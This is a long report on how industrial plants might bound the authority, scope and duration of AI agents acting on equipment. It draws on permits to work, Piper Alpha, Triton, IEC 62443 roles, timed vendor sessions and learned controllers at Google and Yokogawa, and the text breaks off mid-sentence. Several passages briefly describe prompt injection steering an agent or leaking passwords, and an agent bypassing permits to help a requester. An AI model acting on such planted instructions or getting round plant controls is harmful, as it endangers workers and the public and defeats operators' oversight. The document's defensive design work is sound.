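# Authority, scope and duration of permissions for AI agents in industrial environments

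## What it means to let software act in a plant

When a company lets an AI agent work in an industrial plant, it gives software permission to act on physical equipment. That equipment is part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or change physical processes in equipment such as pumps, valves, furnaces and power lines. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, which are functions it can call, such as one that reads a temperature or one that opens a valve. Plants have used automation for decades, and they have long had ways of deciding which people may operate which equipment. An agent doesn't fit neatly into either arrangement, because it acts without a person operating it, as automation does, but nobody has specified in advance exactly what it will do.

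### The levels of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the physical process at level 0 to the business offices at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, published guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology (OT). The guidance covers the model level by level, showing where AI already works or might work.

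| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1, controllers | Industrial computers, often programmable logic controllers (PLCs), that read sensors and drive equipment | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
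| 2, supervisory systems | Operators' screens and the software that oversees one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3, site systems | Production-management software and historians, the databases of past process values | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business network | Office and corporate computing | Large language models and AI agents, for workflow and for analysis of plant data |

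Large language models (LLMs), which read and write ordinary language, are mostly at the top of this table and work on copies of plant data. The models at levels 0 to 3 are mostly narrower ones that make predictions from numbers. The software most able to plan and act is therefore furthest from the equipment, and plants keep it there on purpose. In its 2023 guide to OT security, the US standards institute NIST recommends firewall rules that stop level 4 devices from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. Some plants also install a data diode, which passes data in only one direction. An agent on the far side of an outbound data diode can read plant data and give advice, but it cannot write anything to the plant, whatever permissions it has.

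A company that wants an agent to act on equipment therefore has to open a path down to the OT network or move the agent to a lower level. Intruders can also use an open path, and CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without lasting inbound access. Moving the agent down puts it inside the network perimeter. NIST observes that users inside the perimeter of a conventional network are typically trusted and often have broad access.

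### Actions in rising order of consequence

Reading data is the least intrusive thing an agent can do, but it still carries risks. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional case in which an AI system uses a generator's sensor readings and maintenance records to detect failures 30 days ahead. In that case, collecting the data must not push the network past 80% of its bandwidth. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide to running plants on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside, warns that ordinary active scanning may knock an old device offline. Reading can also leak network diagrams and logic drawings, which stay useful to an attacker for years.

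The generator system moves up to advising when it recommends a date for taking the machine out of service. A person still decides, and if the prediction is wrong, the likely loss is a part replaced too early. How much protection that person adds depends on whether they can still disagree with the system, and an operator who accepts every recommendation unread has in practice let the software act. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI weakens manual skill, and they suggest training staff to check its output against a different sensor or their own senses.

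Writing a setpoint is the first action that reaches the process without a person in between. A setpoint is the target value that a controller tries to hold, such as a temperature or a chlorine level. In the distributed control systems that NIST describes for refineries and waterworks, a supervisory computer sends setpoints to controllers in the field, and an agent with this power takes over part of that computer's job. The controller subtracts the measured value from the setpoint and works on the difference, $e$. In a very common scheme, proportional-integral-derivative control, it computes its output $u$, say the opening of a fuel valve, as

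$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

where the three constants $K$ are numbers that engineers chose when they tuned the loop. An agent that raises a furnace's target from 800 to 820 °C changes $e$ and leaves the constants, the valve's limits and the shutdown rules alone. That is a real restraint, though the loop will hold a wrong target as steadily as a right one. Hence the interest in an operating envelope, the range of values, rates of change and plant states within which an automated action is allowed.

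Changing control logic means changing the formula or the rules around it. An agent might raise $K_p$, so that the valve moves further in response to the same error, or delete the rule that keeps a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. Engineers normally make such changes from a dedicated workstation, and many controllers have a physical key for the purpose. NIST advises plants to leave the key in the "Run" position except while somebody is actively programming. CISA and its partners expect equipment vendors to sell devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control", so companies may be offered this capability as a product feature before they have considered whether to allow it.

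Alarms and safety systems are the top level. A safety system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when a reading passes a set limit. Software acts at this level if it raises the pressure at which a reactor shuts down, or even if it only widens an alarm limit so that fewer alarms appear on the control-room screen. Such a change may not affect the process immediately, but it removes the protection that alarms and shutdowns normally provide against a bad setpoint or a bad edit to the logic. Many plants keep the safety system fully independent for that reason, although NIST notes that some newer products combine it with ordinary control. Attackers have deliberately targeted safety systems with Trisis, one of the malware packages that CISA lists as tailored to OT and critical infrastructure.

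The order is rough, since a setpoint on a large reactor can do more harm than a new program on a conveyor belt. It also does not match the distinction most access controls make between reading and writing. Control systems present their data as tags, named data points that software can read or write, and CISA describes setting read and write permissions tag by tag. A setpoint and an alarm limit may both be writable tags on the same controller. An agent with a general permission to write to that controller is therefore allowed both to make a routine adjustment and to remove the alarm.

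### Why office permissions do not carry over

An agent working in a plant can cause physical changes that nobody can undo, such as pumping chlorine into a water main, whereas a spreadsheet it deletes can be restored from a backup. NIST lists deaths in the surrounding community, the release of hazardous materials and contaminated products among the possible consequences of an incident in operational technology (OT). It also notes that OT programmes put safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality, while information-security programmes put confidentiality first, followed by integrity and availability.

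Stopping an industrial process also has consequences. Many processes run continuously, companies schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and restarting a machine, the usual remedy in an office, may not be an option. This challenges the old assumption that a mistaken refusal of access is safe and soon noticed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave this as a reason to refuse access by default. In a plant, a mistaken refusal can cause an accident, for example if it blocks a command to close a feed valve. CISA accordingly calls emergency access "non-negotiable", and NIST wants strict access control that does not hamper operators. Anyone designing a permission system for a plant needs to work out what will happen to the process when the system blocks a command.

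Plant equipment also stays in service longer than office computers, which last three to five years. NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and says that a system can pass 20. Older devices often lack encryption, error logging and password protection, and may not have the spare memory or processing power to add them. A company therefore cannot count on being able to install a modern permission check in a controller from 2006. It has to put the check in front of the controller and make sure that no other path bypasses it.

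The most awkward difference, also explained by age, is that many industrial protocols carry no proof of who sent a command. In Modbus, which is still widely used, a command to write a value contains a device number, an operation code, the address of the value and the new value, but no field that identifies the sender. The controller carries out any well-formed command that reaches it, whether from the operator's console, an agent or an intruder's laptop. CISA wrote in April 2026, "Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption."

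Better protocols have existed for over twenty years. In February 2026 CISA published a study of why plants do not use them, based on interviews in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. The government technology news outlet MeriTalk quotes the study's finding that many owners still run protocols without "basic authentication and integrity checks". According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did. Some protective messages on electrical grids must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators doubted that older processors could do the cryptography in time. They also worried that an expired certificate, the digital document used to verify a device's identity, might cause a critical safety message to be lost.

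Part of the resistance comes from confusing signing with encryption. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, while encryption hides the contents. Many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make their own monitoring harder. Permissions depend on signatures, which a plant can use without encrypting its messages. If devices cannot sign messages, the plant can place a gateway in front of them to authenticate the traffic, but messages between the gateway and the devices remain as exposed as before.

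The equipment therefore does not enforce an agent's permissions if they exist only in a document. A company may have a written rule that a certain agent can adjust one setpoint and nothing else, but the controller cannot identify which agent sent a command, or whether the sender was an agent at all.

### How an agent differs from a fixed control program

A conventional control program follows rules such as "if the tank level passes 90%, stop the inlet pump". It produces the same output whenever the inputs and stored values are the same. Engineers can read it, test it against the cases they care about, and predict what it will do next year. Approving the program amounts to approving its behaviour, so a plant hardly needs a separate permission for each action.

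An agent may respond to the same instruction with different actions. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that engineers usually build randomness into LLMs, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Suppose an operator at a waterworks tells an agent that the chlorine reading at the outlet is low and asks it to bring the reading back to target. The agent might raise the dosing setpoint one time and slow the flow another time, so that the same dose treats less water. A third time, it might conclude that the sensor is faulty and request a calibration. An engineer could defend any of these actions, but they affect different equipment and carry different risks.

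Turning down the randomness has a limited effect on how predictable an agent is, because its input differs every time. Besides the request, the input may include recent readings, maintenance notes and the results of the agent's earlier steps. It may also include instructions planted by an attacker, which the model treats as part of its task. This is called prompt injection. The agencies recommend checks that keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds, which is a more modest aim than predicting them.

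Variable behaviour also makes security monitoring harder. Traffic on OT networks is repetitive, and NIST recommends using this regularity to spot anomalies. An agent that solves the same problem in three ways widens the range of normal traffic, which makes an intruder's commands easier to miss.

### The five questions a grant must answer

A company that cannot approve an agent's behaviour in advance can still approve limits on it. It can set them in a grant, a recorded permission that states who may act, on whose authority, on what, within which limits and until when. The vocabulary comes from office computing. Saltzer and Schroeder used "grant" to mean authorising a "principal", the entity that holds the authorisation and is the unit of accountability. They also gave the classic statement of least privilege, the rule that an actor receives only the access its task needs. This rule limits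 the damage from an error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a fixed program, whose needs an engineer can list from its code. The waterworks agent's needs depend on which remedy it picks, and a company wants an agent partly because it can pick. A grant that covers every remedy gives the agent access to the dosing pump, the flow control and the sensor settings all at once. If the grant covers only the dosing setpoint, the agent will sometimes have to ask a person because it can't carry out the sensible remedy itself. For equipment that can hurt someone, the narrow grant is the better starting point, because a person can widen it after watching the agent work.

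Plants already ask much of this at the door. A badge system, as NIST describes it, controls who may enter, when and for how long, and keeps a log of every attempt. It has little to say about what people do once they are inside. A grant for an agent has to answer five questions:

1. *Which system?* A product name is too loose, since a vendor can replace the model behind it overnight. The grant has to identify the particular agent and version, and CISA and its partners want logs to show an AI identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.
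2. *On whose authority?* Software cannot answer for an injury. A named person or role has to, and that person must have held the authority in the first place. Shared operator accounts, which CISA says are common in some plants, blur the answer.
3. *With what scope?* Scope means the actions, equipment and values that a grant covers. "May write to the dosing controller" is too coarse; the grant has to name the tags, the permitted values and the plant states in which the permission holds.
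4. *For how long?* Equipment, staff and models all change, and a permission that made sense during a two-week trial may make none a year later.
5. *Visible to whom?* An auditor can wait for a record, but the operator on shift needs to know at once that an agent, and not a colleague or a fault, has just moved a setpoint. Many older OT devices log very little, so a plant often has to create that record outside the device.

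## How plants have granted authority to people, from work permits to timed remote sessions

Plants have been setting limits on what work people may do, and for how long, for decades, and their oldest method is the paper permit to work. Most jobs need only a written procedure. Plants use permits for the few jobs that can kill people when one team doesn't know what another is doing, such as welding near fuel, climbing into a vessel or cutting into a pipe that carries something poisonous. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regards the permit mainly as a means of communication between managers, operators and the people doing the job. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* describes it as a formal system for stating exactly what work people will do and when, and which parts of the plant are safe.

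### A permit from request to hand-back

Suppose a fitter has to replace a leaking seal on a solvent pump. Somebody first asks for the work, and HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems*, the regulator's main text on the subject, calls this person the originator. An issuer with authority over that part of the plant assesses the job and writes a permit that allows only the replacement of the seal on that pump, in that building, between 08:00 and 16:00 that day. Operators then isolate the pump by cutting the power to its motor, closing the valves on both sides and draining the solvent between them, and the issuer records each isolation on the permit. The fitter becomes the permit's holder by signing to show that he understands the risks and precautions. A copy goes on a board where anyone about to start a pump can check it.

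The permit expires at 16:00 even if the new seal isn't in. In that case, the issuer suspends the permit, the fitter leaves the pump in a safe state, and the outgoing shift tells the incoming one what to expect. When the fitter has finished the job, he hands the pump back. The issuer checks it and cancels the permit before operators open the valves and restore the power. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, a guide for officials who assess hazardous sites, lists failure to hand plant over in a safe condition among the possible causes of a major accident.

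Much of the way plants grant authority to people also suits AI agents. A permission can specify the pump, the action and the hours. The equivalent of hand-back is for an operator to check the setpoints an agent has left before taking over the control loop.

The number of permits is harder to manage. HSE already advises sites to ease the rush at the start of a shift by spreading the work out or providing more authorisers. An agent that adjusts a setpoint every five minutes would need 96 permits in an eight-hour shift. No issuer could assess them one by one, so a single grant has to cover a class of actions, and a responsible person no longer looks at the equipment just before each action.

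An agent also lacks a permit holder's senses and has only the tags it can read. A fitter who smells solvent while loosening a bolt will stop, even though his permit allows him to continue, and every permit relies on this to some degree. People's judgement fails too. HSE describes a case in which an employee knowingly bypassed the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed the breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air. An agent built to help whoever asks could make the same mistake, which is a reason to put the permit check where the agent can't bypass it.

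### Two permits for one pump

The best-known failure of a permit system happened on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. *Piper Alpha*, by the chemical engineers Macleod and Richardson, retells what Lord Cullen's public inquiry pieced together, mostly from witnesses because the wreck was on the seabed. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a mostly propane liquid that separates from the gas. One ran while the other was on standby.

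Pump A was out of service that day for work on its motor coupling, which the maintenance crew had not yet started. Under a separate permit, workers had removed the pump's pressure relief valve, which belonged about 15 metres away and one floor up. In its place they had almost certainly fitted a blind flange, a plate that closes off an open pipe. Nobody tested the flange for leaks. The valve was ready to go back before the shift ended but, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018), there was no lifting equipment to hoist it into position. The crew left the job for the next day rather than work overtime. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*, the supervisor suspended the permit and returned it without telling operations staff the status of the job.

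At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that pump A was out for maintenance and that the maintenance had not begun, so starting it was reasonable. They did not know about the valve. The platform displayed suspended permits in the safety office instead of the control room and filed them by trade, not by location, so even a visit to the office might not have helped. The inquiry concluded that the operators probably began restarting pump A, and that as little as 30 kg of condensate escaped through the flange in half a minute. The first explosion came at about 22:00.

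Nothing physically prevented the operators from restarting the pump. They could do so by restoring its power, reconnecting the air supply to its valves and pressing buttons on a local panel. The isolation valves were not locked shut, so the permit could prevent a restart only if the operators had read it.

Occidental, which ran the platform, required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site together and sign off each permit. But the operators were busy with their own handover at shift change, so maintenance staff took to signing the permit and leaving it in an office. Macleod and Richardson report that Cullen found the written procedure inadequate too. A rigger's death on the platform ten months earlier had exposed weaknesses in both permits and handovers, and Occidental had not corrected them.

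If an agent had held a grant to start the standby pump whenever the duty pump stopped, it would have started pump A sooner than the night shift did, and it would have been acting within its scope. Nobody can judge a grant to operate equipment without considering the other permissions in force. Each command has to be checked against every live or suspended permit on the same equipment and on anything connected to it by pipe or cable.

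Software could check permits better than people, since it can check every permit before every start, including at shift change. But the permits have to be electronic and use the same equipment names as the control system. The plant also needs a reliable record of how its equipment is connected. At Piper Alpha, a search for "pump A" would have missed a permit that named only a valve on the floor above. With paper permits, an agent would have no more information than Piper Alpha's night shift had. HSE advises sites that move to electronic permits to assess the risks of the changeover, and to train people in the permit process as well as in the software.

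### Keys and overrides that outlive the job

Piper Alpha had another permission that nobody ended. Its fire-water pumps could start automatically, but the crew switched them to manual whenever divers were in the sea. The pumps' suction could injure a diver near the inlets. Diving was so frequent that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. Other platforms temporarily overrode automatic start only while divers worked close to the inlets. When fire broke out on Piper Alpha, somebody had to go to the pumps to start them, but smoke and flames kept everyone from reaching them.

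The physical key on a controller can go wrong in the same way. In the run position, the controller executes its program and rejects changes to it. In the program position, it accepts new logic. Many controllers also have a remote position, which lets software on the network switch between these modes, though what the remote position allows differs between makers.

In 2017 intruders used the Triton malware, also called Trisis, to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The key switch was reportedly in the program position even though nobody at the plant was programming, which let the intruders rewrite the safety system's logic. Investigators found the malware after some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down.

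Presumably an engineer had turned the key for a legitimate job and not turned it back. The plant could run normally with the key in that position, so nobody had a reason to notice. Unlike a paper permit, which has a time written on it, a key switch has no expiry time and isn't tied to a name. While it is set to "program", it lets in anyone who can reach the controller over the network. If a plant leaves its keys in the remote or program position so that an agent can tune control loops, every other user and any intruder gets the same access.

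Used properly, though, the key is one of the best limits on an agent, because no software can turn it. CISA recommends multifactor authentication (proof of identity from at least two sources) for changes to the logic or firmware of critical systems, and notes that plants commonly use physical access as the second factor. Even an agent with stolen or excessive credentials can't load new logic until a person goes to the cabinet and turns the key. But many controllers still accept new setpoints with the key at "run".

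A key controls when somebody can change the logic, but not whether the change is a good one. For that, plants have a process called management of change. As CISA describes it, a board drawn from several disciplines reviews each proposal:

- engineers check that it is feasible and worth doing;
- safety staff look for effects on safety systems;
- operations staff plan for any outage;
- maintenance staff estimate the long-term cost.

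The board also confirms that the equipment can physically handle the change. A manager then authorises it, and staff back up the full system immediately before and after. CISA wants changes to access policies to go through the same process. By that rule, widening an agent's scope is an engineering change to the plant, and an administrator shouldn't be able to make it alone. The process is necessarily too slow for an agent that rewrites logic several times a day, which is a good reason not to let an agent rewrite logic.

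### From permits to roles

A permit covers one job, but an operator at a screen may take hundreds of actions in a shift. Networked plants therefore turned to roles, which are standing sets of permissions attached to a post. The main international standard here is IEC 62443-3-3, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2013. It requires a control system to identify and authenticate human users and, above the lowest of four security levels, software processes and devices. The standard therefore covered non-human actors long before anyone thought of connecting a language model to a plant. The system must also enforce what each user, process or device may do, and administrators must be able to assign permissions by role.

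Some of the standard's provisions cover situations that fixed roles handle badly. A supervisor can override a user's normal permissions for a set time or sequence of events, for example when the person with the right role is absent. At the highest security level, an action that could seriously affect the process needs two approvals, though the standard warns against requiring both when an immediate response is necessary, as in an emergency shutdown. A remote session must end after a set period of inactivity or when the user who began it closes it.

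Dual approval suits an agent well if a person gives the second approval. It offers much less protection if a second copy of the same model gives it, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake. Closing sessions after inactivity hardly works for agents. An engineer who goes to lunch stops typing, so the session closes, but an agent that reads a tag every ten seconds never looks idle, even when it has finished its task. Its session needs to end at a fixed time or when the task is done.

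The IEC 62443 series also divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and conduits, which are protected channels through which zones communicate. CISA recommends dividing plants into small segments that can each keep running when their links to the outside fail. It also cautions that a division shown on a network diagram may not exist in practice, because someone may have misconfigured a switch or written an access rule that allows too much traffic.

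The same guide advises plants not to connect the system that manages office accounts to the one that manages OT accounts. If the two are connected, intruders can use stolen office credentials to get into plant systems. An agent that both reads office e-mail and adjusts equipment would recreate that connection, even on a well-divided network. It would be safer to use two agents with separate identities and let the office agent only send requests.

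Zones control which machines can communicate, while roles can control access more finely, down to a single tag. OPC UA, a protocol that many newer control systems use to exchange data, represents each tag as a node and lets administrators attach permissions to it. They can let one role read the tag's value, let another write it, and hide the tag from a third. The protocol's specification names some standard roles, including Observer, Operator and Engineer. A server can assign these roles based on a user's name, a certificate or the connecting application.

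At a waterworks, an administrator can let a dosing agent write the chlorine setpoint but only read the alarm limit on the same controller. Giving the agent the existing Operator role would take less effort, but that role probably also includes permissions to silence alarms, start pumps and change the flow, because the plant designed it for people who would know when not to use them.

Even a role made for the agent only grants or denies permission to write a tag, without limiting the value. A role that lets an operator set chlorine to 1.0 milligrams per litre also lets them set it to 10. To prevent that, the plant relies on training and on the operator's knowledge that people drink the water. For an agent, somebody has to express that judgement as numerical limits, in an operating envelope, and install a check that blocks any value outside them.

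### Remote engineers and timed sessions

The person who knows a compressor best often works for its manufacturer, hundreds of miles away. Plants therefore let outside engineers connect remotely, although CISA calls remote access "a major weakness in OT".

In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre led a group of agencies, including CISA and the FBI, in publishing principles for secure connections to OT. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Agencies Release New Guidance to Secure Industrial Networks* reports that they want networks designed to be secure and less exposed to attackers. A plant therefore has to decide whether a connection should exist before it decides which engineer may use it. It also makes sense for the plant to decide whether it should have a permanent link to a vendor's cloud before it grants authority to an agent that runs there.

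Where a link does exist, CISA strongly recommends a jump host. This is a hardened computer in a buffer network at the edge of the OT network, and it is the only entrance for remote users. Engineers log in to it with multifactor authentication and connect to the equipment from there. This adds an identity check in front of controllers that have none, and some jump hosts built for OT can also record sessions and limit their hours.

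Remote access to a plant shouldn't automatically include the ability to change things. Many plants intend it only for reading data or for emergency changes, but CISA observes that they cannot enforce this limit without privileged access management. Under this practice, security staff find every account that could compromise the plant's safety or integrity and put it under special control. They keep the passwords in a vault, a protected store that can also replace them regularly. The plant records each privileged session and sends the records out of the OT network over a path that nobody can use to get back in.

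The strictest form is just-in-time access, which gives a user privileged access when needed and only for a short, fixed period. If the compressor's maker has to install an update on Tuesday, the plant opens the account for that one machine at 14:00 and closes it at 16:00. If someone steals the engineer's password on Wednesday, it will not work. According to CISA, operators frequently use this method for outside vendors. CISA also points out that access must be granted on time. If an engineer regularly waits an hour for approval, somebody at the plant will eventually set up an unofficial modem or leave an account open, leaving the plant worse off than before.

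On 2 December 2026, speakers from security companies described a similar arrangement at an event for US federal agencies. Their companies sell such products, so they have an interest in promoting it. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that Walid Dimachkie of Appgate advised agencies to assume that a contractor's device is already compromised. He said an intermediary should insert the password into the session so that the contractor never sees it, and staff should watch the session live and be able to end it at once. Justin Chin of Ping Identity proposed gateways that examine every transaction, not just the login. He suggested running them in monitoring-only mode at first, then tightening the rules gradually so that a bad rule does not interrupt the plant.

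An agent resembles an outside contractor in most relevant respects, so the timed remote session needs less alteration than any other arrangement plants have made for people. Withholding the password is even more valuable than with a person, because prompt injection might induce a language model to reveal anything in its input. Live supervision is the weak point, because a colleague can follow an engineer who opens three screens and types one command, but not an agent that sends forty commands in a minute. A recording helps explain the damage only afterwards. Multifactor authentication also means something different when a person confirms a login for the agent, since that person approves the session without knowing what the agent will do in it. Most of the protection must therefore come from the check on each transaction.

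The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its own information sheet on 8 October 2026, applying zero trust, the approach behind CISA's guide, to defence equipment. MeriTalk reports that the sheet is mainly for owners and operators of national security systems, Department of War networks and defence contractors' networks, and that the NSA's announcement set no deadline. The sheet mostly extends existing policy, since the Pentagon had already published its own requirements in November 2025. MeriTalk counted 105 activities and outcomes in those requirements, 84 of which form the minimum target.

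ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA describes AI in OT as a source of new risks and new points of attack. The agency also wants continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications. The check on workflows matters most for agents. A fitter shows his permit once, in the morning, and people assume he spends the day on the pump it names. But an agent can have a genuine identity, run on an approved machine and still be doing a job nobody gave it, which a check on users and devices alone would not reveal.

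### When there is no time to ask

Operators must be able to bypass all these controls in an emergency. If the pressure in a vessel is 3 bar below its limit and rising by 1 bar a minute, the operator has three minutes to act, and a forgotten password and a call to the help desk can take that long. The emergency may also have disabled the access system. Macleod and Richardson describe how the first explosions on Piper Alpha badly damaged the control room and put the radio room out of action. A permission check that depended on either room would have failed within seconds.

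Under IEC 62443-3-3, access controls must not prevent essential functions, and the accounts people use for those functions must not be locked, even temporarily. Plants usually also keep emergency accounts, known as break-glass accounts. The password might be kept in a sealed envelope in the control room. Anyone on shift can open it without asking, but the broken seal shows that somebody has, and the plant then reviews what happened and changes the password. CISA asks for procedures written in advance, accounts with limited lifespans and strict auditing. Chin, as reported by MeriTalk, advises registering contractors on a local system ahead of time, which lets them keep their access if an outside connection is lost.

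A break-glass account lets someone act in an emergency without prior permission and account for it afterwards. This works reasonably well for people because operators know that a manager will ask why they used the account. An agent has no job to lose, so it lacks that deterrent. It may also be wrong about the emergency because a sensor has failed or an intruder has supplied a false reading, and an account that bypasses every limit would leave nothing to restrict its response. Agents should therefore not have break-glass accounts. If a plant wants an agent to act in an emergency, it can include the few permitted actions in the agent's ordinary grant and leave the fast shutdown to the safety system, which needs no login.

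The emergency procedure should let people take control away from the agent. CISA tells plants to decide in advance who may disconnect a system during a cyber incident and when to shut down or carry on. An intruder in the safety network may justify stopping production, while one on a disconnected engineering workstation may not. Operators need the same advance authority to disconnect an agent, and a switch that works even if the agent, its gateway and the office network have all failed. Plants also need to plan for what a disconnection would interrupt. Dimachkie warned agencies against automatic countermeasures in OT because the process they interrupt "could be the clean water going to a base".

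## Learning controllers allowed to write setpoints, from 2016

Permits and timed sessions are designed for people who do a job and then stop. Companies could no longer rely on that pattern when they began to use learned controllers, programs that learn to run a process from past data or from trial and error in a simulator. Such a controller may adjust equipment every few minutes for a year without anyone approving each adjustment. Two early cases are well documented, though almost all the information comes from the companies involved.

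### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators decided whether to apply each one. DeepMind claimed a 40% cut in the cooling bill. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and that the operators themselves asked whether the system could save as much without that work.

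Google announced the change in August 2018. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the algorithm was by then managing cooling at several data centres on its own. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards any combination in which it has low confidence. It then picks the remaining combination that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints that the operators defined.

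That list is the first of two checks. The software runs in the cloud and sends its chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system compares them with its own constraints before applying them. This second check still works if the cloud software has a fault or somebody tampers with the instructions on the way.

Operators can exit AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary automation rules. If the AI system violates a safety constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Google smooths these transfers so that the equipment's operation doesn't change abruptly.

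Gamble and Gao report that the saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They measured the energy used per unit of cooling against the period before AI control, so the figure does not apply to a data centre's total electricity use. It is below the 40% claimed for the advisory system, but Google had confined the autonomous version to a narrower operating range, and the two figures may not share a baseline.

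The improvement came from more training data, so the controller running in July 2018 differed slightly from the one Google had switched on. It also surprised its operators by producing colder water than normal in winter, when doing so takes less energy. The limits allowed this useful change, which nobody had thought of, but would also have allowed a harmful change of the same size. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the limits as the technology matured. Their account covers the system's first months, so its figures may not describe Google's cooling today.

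### Two valves on a distillation column

The Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the materials company JSR applied the idea in a chemical plant, where a mistake can do much more harm than in a data centre. Their software controlled part of a distillation column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. Yokogawa's Hiraoki Kanokogi explains in an Indian Chemical News interview, *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, that a person had previously adjusted two valves by hand, balancing product quality against the use of waste heat.

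According to Yokogawa (2022), the software set the valve openings directly, whereas an agent that writes setpoints acts through a conventional control loop. Conventional control had never coped with this part of the column, particularly when rain or snow suddenly changed the air temperature. Yokogawa also describes two arrangements that give the AI less direct control, in which it enters setpoints for existing loops or only suggests them to an operator.

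The companies spent 18 months on the project, most of it before the 35 days began. The software learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data. The companies then tested it against past operating records, including its behavior in situations where problems had occurred. Next they tried it on live readings and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. It controlled the real valves only after these tests, with the plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown still in place and a plan ready for an AI malfunction.

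The trial resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. In March 2023 ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's elastomers business, formally adopted the software for the plant after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems in that time, despite swings of about 40 °C in outside temperature, and reports that the same model still worked after modifications to the plant. Yokogawa, which sells the technology, claims a 40% reduction in steam and carbon dioxide compared with manual control. The comparison covers the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, so it is a poor guide to the plant's total consumption. ENEOS Materials said it would look into using the software on other processes and plants.

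### An envelope outside the model

Both companies set limits on their controllers that did not depend on what the controllers had learned. Together, such limits form the operating envelope. For example, if a learned controller sets the target temperature of a building's chilled water, its envelope might allow values from 6 to 12 °C and changes of at most 0.5 °C every five minutes. It might also allow changes only while two chillers are running and nobody has a live permit to work on either.

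Engineers often train the controller to respect these limits too, but they can't read a neural network and confirm that it will do so for every possible set of readings. A separate program that makes three comparisons is short enough to read and test. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the check also doesn't become harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't verify it again when the controller changes. That suits a system like Google's, which changed as it learned. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

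NAMUR, an association that writes recommendations on automation for the process industries, has set out much of this arrangement in its recommendation NE 194. It covers outside applications that work with a plant's control system, and its requirements include:

- configurable limits on values and their rates of change;
- "freeze times", which help catch a reading that has stopped moving;
- a watchdog that monitors whether the application is still available;
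- a defined sequence for switching the application on and off;
- management of which variables it may write;
- fallback logic for when it switches off.

Fallback control is the conventional or manual control that takes over when an AI system stops or loses its authority. At Google, the fallback is ordinary automation. The JSR column had no automatic method to return to, so its fallback was presumably an experienced operator adjusting two valves. Masataka Masutani, who ran production technology at the plant's owner, said he welcomed the software partly because such operators were retiring. A plant in that position has to keep training operators on a task they rarely perform, or accept a shutdown as its fallback.

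Somebody also has to decide when the AI gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from latched ones, which wait for a separate condition, such as an operator's approval. An unlatched system may switch back and forth and wear out a valve. Waiting for an operator loses some production, but it means the plant gets the same inspection that a permit requires before a pump goes back into service.

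### The safe-set rule

A process can be within all its limits and already certain to break them. Suppose that the level in a tank must not pass 95%. The inlet valve closes slowly, so fallback control can reduce the rate of rise by only 0.5 percentage points per minute in each minute. If the level is rising at $r$ points per minute, it will climb by a further

$$\frac{r^2}{2 \times 0.5} = r^2$$

points before it stops. A tank at 90% and rising by 2 points a minute will peak at 94%. At the same level but rising by 3 points a minute, it would reach 99%, so it will overflow the limit whatever the controller does next. A check that looks only at the level accepts both.

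Control engineers therefore separate the allowed set $C_A$, which contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment, from the safe set $C_S$. The safe set contains only states from which the process can stay within the limits for ever:

$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_A \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

Here $x$ is the state of the process, which for the tank is the level and its rate of rise. The allowed set is every state with a level of 95% or less. While the level is rising, the safe set is every state in which the level plus $r^2$ is 95 or less. The safe set depends on the fallback control, and a faster valve would enlarge it.

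Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, state the rule for each action as

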